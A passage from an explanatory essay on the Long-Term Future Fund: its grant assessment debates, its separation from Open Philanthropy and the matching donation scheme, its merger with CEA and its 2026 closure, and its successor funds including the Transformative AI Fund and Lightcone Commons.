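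People at the fund also disagreed about whether the idea itself had been sensible. The colleague thought educational games were probably doomed. *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips, had drawn more than 450,000 players in 11 days, yet the colleague knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it. The evaluator knew several people who had discovered safety ideas through the game and guessed that this alone was worth over $100,000.

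The evaluator's most revealing remark was that the LTFF had made the grant at the peak of FTX-era funding, when good opportunities were extremely hard to find, and that by 2024 it would probably have fallen below the fund's bar. The weakest grants of mid-2022 may therefore have been worse than those before or after, even if the managers judged them just as carefully. Bergal mentioned no such dip in quality.

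Nicolae could raise the case only because the recipient was in the database, but the entry didn't include the grant's result. Another commenter, who had examined EA Funds for a 2022 criticism contest, had found no published assessment by EA Funds of how its grants turned out. The fund did collect progress reports from grantees every six months and used them when grantees reapplied. The evaluator was sad about the lack of public retrospectives and would have prioritized them with more time.

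Others in the discussion suggested paying an outsider to do it. One proposed spending 2% of the grant budget on this, and wanted the fund to label its long shots in advance so that nobody could later excuse a failed grant by calling it a long shot. The LTFF gave away $9.1 million in the year to March 2023, so 2% would have been about $180,000.

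## How did the fund separate from Open Philanthropy, and what became of it?

Bergal's departure was part of a wider separation between EA Funds and Open Philanthropy, which her essay hardly discusses. The public account comes from the update Parikh posted the same day.

### The ties between the two organisations

Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, and Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, worked on the same team at Open Philanthropy. Claire Zabel, who supervised them there, also sat on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity, to which the LTFF legally belonged. She met Parikh regularly to hear his news and advise him on everything from daily problems to strategy.

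Open Philanthropy had also paid all of EA Funds' operating costs over the previous year. Parikh put these at about $700,000 a year for the four funds. In a fundraising appeal later that month, Zhang reported that Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 and 84% of the Infrastructure Fund's.

Parikh pointed out that most of the LTFF's money came from elsewhere and that Open Philanthropy's grants had few restrictions. Open Philanthropy as an organisation saw little of the fund's activities, though Bergal and Daniel saw a lot. But the fund's deference to Open Philanthropy was probably a bigger issue than formal control. Parikh had argued several times with fund managers who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either he or Open Philanthropy's own evaluator of EA Funds thought necessary. Kagan similarly recalled that the fund relied on Open Philanthropy's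 opinion of ambitious new organisations.

### Why both sides wanted more distance

After the FTX Future Fund shut down, both Parikh and Open Philanthropy became more interested in a visibly independent grantmaker. Open Philanthropy's staff approached Parikh with proposals in early 2023.

Parikh hoped that small projects would depend less on a single funder and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. People who expect to need Open Philanthropy's money have a reason to keep criticism private, and a second funder only helps if applicants believe it makes its own decisions. EA Funds could also pursue activities that Open Philanthropy found less promising, and each organisation would suffer less from the other's mistakes. Zhang added that Open Philanthropy wanted to limit risks to its reputation.

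Zabel explained Open Philanthropy's side in a section of Parikh's post. She wanted the funds to rely less on her organisation's opinion, but to have time to find other supporters. Open Philanthropy was trying to encourage other grantmakers, who might notice things it had missed, while saving its own money for the projects it thought best. She said the funds had reasonable processes and had often supported projects that looked valuable and that Open Philanthropy hadn't come across. But she warned donors not to take Open Philanthropy's continued support as a strong endorsement.

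The separation was looser than some readers assumed. When Jeroen Willems said it was really important that nobody work for both organisations, Daniel Eth replied that the plan applied only to fund chairs, not ordinary managers. Even for chairs, Parikh said a future overlap was unlikely but did not rule it out. When another reader asked how the change would bring in different perspectives, Parikh said the funds wouldn't deliberately work against Open Philanthropy's views but would sometimes reach different decisions.

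Parikh also expected drawbacks. EA Funds would have to spend much more time raising money, and he estimated that it had been spending about 100 times as long on evaluating grants as on fundraising. It would probably have to reject good applications for lack of funds. He expected the two chairs to be hard to replace.

### The donation match

Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match. For six months it would add $2 for every $1 the public gave, up to $3.5 million for each of the two funds. It excluded the largest donors from the match because Zabel didn't want the funds to swap one dominant supporter for another.

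Zhang thought the match would also make donations count for more. Previously, an extra dollar from the public might have led Open Philanthropy to give the fund a dollar less and spend it elsewhere. With the match, each extra dollar brought in two more, up to the cap.

Parikh thought the LTFF could usefully spend $1 million a month. He expected about $120,000 a month in donations, which the match would triple to $360,000, leaving a gap of $640,000. He calculated that another $213,000 a month from the public, or about $1.27 million over six months, would close the gap once matched.

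This calculation overlooked the cap. The table works through the six months with the cap applied.

| | Expected donations | Parikh's goal | Enough to reach $6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public donations | $0.72 million | $1.99 million | $2.50 million |
| Open Philanthropy's match | $1.44 million | $3.50 million | $3.50 million |
| Total | $2.16 million | $5.49 million | $6.00 million |

Even if donors had met Parikh's goal, the fund would have been about half a million dollars short. Zhang corrected for this and asked the public for about $2.7 million, including $200,000 for operating costs.

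On 13 September, Zhang reported that the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. Zhang no longer considered the fund badly short of money for the next six months, though it could still make good use of more. By 21 December the LTFF had claimed its full match, while the Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million of its match. To claim the full amount, the LTFF must have raised at least $1.75 million in eligible donations in under five months, or about $380,000 a month, three times what Parikh had expected. With the match, this came to more than $1 million a month, so the shortage he had feared did not last.

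However, Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of the matched money, a larger share than the 40% it had supplied in 2022. The LTFF may have depended on it more than before during those months, although other donors now decided how much Open Philanthropy gave. The financial separation came later. By April 2025, Open Philanthropy no longer funded EA Funds' grants, but it still contributed to operating costs.

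### The search for a chair

Bergal had suggested a full-time chair as one of several remedies, and in October 2023 she, Zhang and Parikh advertised for one. They offered $120,000 to $240,000 a year, starting with a three-month trial. They planned to give about 30 candidates interviews and paid test tasks. By 21 November they had assessed a first batch of applications but had not finished hiring.

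The fund seems never to have hired the chair it advertised for. In December 2025 Ryan Carey asked under the advertisement whether the fund had decided against hiring one, and got no reply there. EA Funds had only two full-time employees in April 2025, and most of its grantmakers were still part-time contractors. When the LTFF closed, Parikh was leading it while also managing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, another grantmaker in the field.

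The Animal Welfare Fund did get a full-time chair, Karolina Sarek. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) lists the appointment among EA Funds' efforts to increase its grantmaking capacity. CEA later wrote that the animal fund had grown from about $3 million to $10 million in one year under full-time leadership. Although this was only one fund in a different field, its growth persuaded EA Funds to try the same approach with AI.

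### The merger and the pause in grantmaking

In November 2023 the trustees of Effective Ventures' British charity decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations and eventually close the charity. EA Funds therefore needed a new host organisation and chose CEA, which had founded it in 2017 and spun it off in 2020.

Parikh, Robinson and Howie (2025) gave the reasons for the merger in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*. EA Funds was moving more than $10 million a year across several countries, under complicated legal rules, with little operational expertise. They thought it was most likely to survive inside CEA, which had been building up its legal, financial and operations staff. They acknowledged that the merger might make it harder for projects competing with CEA to get funding. They also said they might rename a fund if its staff changed substantially, and that this was most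 likely to happen to the LTFF.

The move was hard on applicants. EA Funds stopped processing new grant recommendations in June and July 2025, and it would not process applications submitted after 9 May until at least 1 August. Someone who applied on 10 May faced a delay of nearly twelve weeks before processing began.

After the pause, EA Funds posted a notice on its website that the LTFF and the Infrastructure Fund were giving priority to registered charities in the United States and Britain. Individuals, whom the LTFF was best known for helping, could still apply but should allow extra time. On the same page, EA Funds still promised that grants were "usually granted within 21 days". Carey had complained in 2023 about a similar outdated promise of an answer within eight weeks.

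### How much was the fund still giving?

EA Funds doesn't appear to have published the LTFF's annual totals for 2024 and 2025. The front page of EA Funds' *Grants Database* counts 1,591 grants by all four funds between 2017 and 2025, but doesn't break the total down by year. Carey also asked whether the LTFF had granted only $750,000 in 2025, and nobody confirmed or corrected the figure.

EA Funds as a whole had shrunk. It paid out about $35 million in 2022, but when CEA advertised for a new director of EA Funds in 2025, it put the usual annual amount at $10 million to $20 million. The British charity spent £2.58 million on grants from all four funds in the year to June 2025, not counting grants paid through the American charity.

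In August 2026, EA Funds reported that the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each. The fund's figures for January 2020 to April 2023 add up to about $19 million, which leaves at most $16 million for the years before 2020 and the 39 months after April 2023 combined. The fund therefore averaged at most about $5 million a year after April 2023, even if it gave away nothing before 2020. That is roughly half its 2022 rate. The 2023 advertisement for a chair gave a target of $5 million to $15 million a year. The estimate after April 2023 is approximate because the figures may not all treat unpaid or private grants in the same way.

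### The closure

Before the fund closed, CEA had planned to rebuild it. In an undated advertisement, CEA sought a full-time head for "a new version" of the LTFF, who would set its strategy, hire a team and, by default, give it a new name.

On 11 August 2026 Parikh announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the managers were stepping back and the fund would close. By 2026 several other funders had large AI safety programmes for technical research, policy and people changing careers. Others were working out how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Parikh thought that spending such sums well depended more on the field's ability to notice and act on important, underrated ideas than on how many hours evaluators had. He and his colleagues also had other work that seemed more valuable to them.

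His last reason was friction with CEA. Many of the grants that excited him most went to individuals or companies, or to work close to politics, and these created legal or reputational risks for CEA and took up a lot of time. He found himself choosing which grants to consider based on what CEA could handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but didn't want to work under it.

The merger was meant to make EA Funds sturdier, but thirteen months after it took effect, Parikh cited the constraints of working inside CEA as a reason to leave. Zhang had voiced a similar frustration before the merger, complaining in 2023 that EA Funds had most of the drawbacks of belonging to Effective Ventures, including lawyers' review of major posts, and very few of the benefits.

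Parikh decided not to hand the LTFF's name to a new team because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team would have started with a reputation it hadn't earned.

About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects like those the LTFF had supported, and gave about $0.9 million to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF). Around $2 million of the $2.8 million was to go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform founded by Oliver Habryka. The managers kept the final say over the full $2.8 million because donors had given the money trusting the managers' judgement.

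### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds launched TAIF on the same day. Its full-time head is Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, also works on it, and EA Funds was recruiting a full-time grantmaker to join them. Parikh is an adviser.

Anyone can still apply to TAIF at any time, which was the LTFF's most distinctive feature. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, most grants are between $10,000 and $150,000, and they rarely exceed $300,000. The LTFF could support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons, but TAIF funds such work only where it overlaps with AI.

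The argument for the new fund starts with the expectation that people who have become rich from AI will donate large sums. In the launch announcement, Lundin said the field had too few organisations able to use the money, partly because founding one means months of uncertain fundraising when a safe job is available. A first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens, but many large funders don't make grants that small. Small funders have to be quick for this argument to hold, because a would-be founder who has to wait may take the safe job.

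Lundin called fast, reliable answers one of the fund's top priorities but declined to publish a target before the team could meet it. That gives applicants less to plan around, though it avoids repeating the LTFF's broken promises. The team also plans quarterly reports with performance figures and explanations of representative grants. Private grants will stay out of the database but count in the reports' totals, which is close to the compromise Devon Fritz proposed in 2021. EA Funds promised the first report before the end of 2026, and it doesn't appear to have come out by early December.

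### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons is a marketplace for funding decisions. Anyone can apply. Each evaluator ranks the projects they would support and says how much money each should get before the next becomes a better use of funds. Funders can follow one or more evaluators, choose projects themselves, or do both. The first evaluators included Habryka, Parikh and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher in AI alignment.

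When several funders want to support the same project, the software divides the bill in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one funder with $3 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and another with $1 million wants to give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger funder pays $75,000 and the smaller funder pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Neither gains by holding back in the hope that the other will pay for everything. Habryka's team had helped develop earlier versions of the software, which other programmes had used to distribute more than $100 million.

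When Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, he expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Applications closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due by about 23 October and further rounds every three months. Someone who applied the day after the deadline would therefore wait about five months for a recommendation, longer than under the LTFF's old fixed rounds. For urgent projects, funders can give selected people a budget to spend immediately, much like Manifund's regrantors, and the next round can repay them.

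Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, called the platform a strong version of an urgently needed idea, though he was also one of the first evaluators. The fee rewards evaluators for winning funders' trust, which is a good incentive only if funders can tell whose judgement deserves that trust. Habryka suggested that funders who didn't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching debates.

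The LTFF's managers were sending donors' money through a platform that one of them had founded, so Lightcone waived its 5% fee on the transfer, which would have been about $100,000. A commenter on the closure post welcomed the waiver but thought the more important conflict of interest was that many grant recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable if everyone recognised it. Kagan had raised the same problem about the LTFF. Lightcone Commons may reduce it, because funders can compare several evaluators' opinions. But evaluators can restrict who sees their reasoning, and no funder can veto another's grant.

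The platform also brought the LTFF's money back alongside money from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor. He tentatively planned to put about $5 million into the first round. Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, offered $10 million if others contributed the same amount. The other tentative commitments came to about $14.3 million, so the round could have met Tallinn's condition without the LTFF.

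### What donors can rely on now

In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can's researchers decided that their recommendation of the LTFF could not carry over to TAIF, which has a different team and scope. They list TAIF as an option for donors but don't recommend it. They had hoped to assess several funds in this area during 2026, but of the eight they approached, only Longview's nuclear weapons fund was ready. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of TAIF in early 2027, when the fund should have made enough grants to examine.
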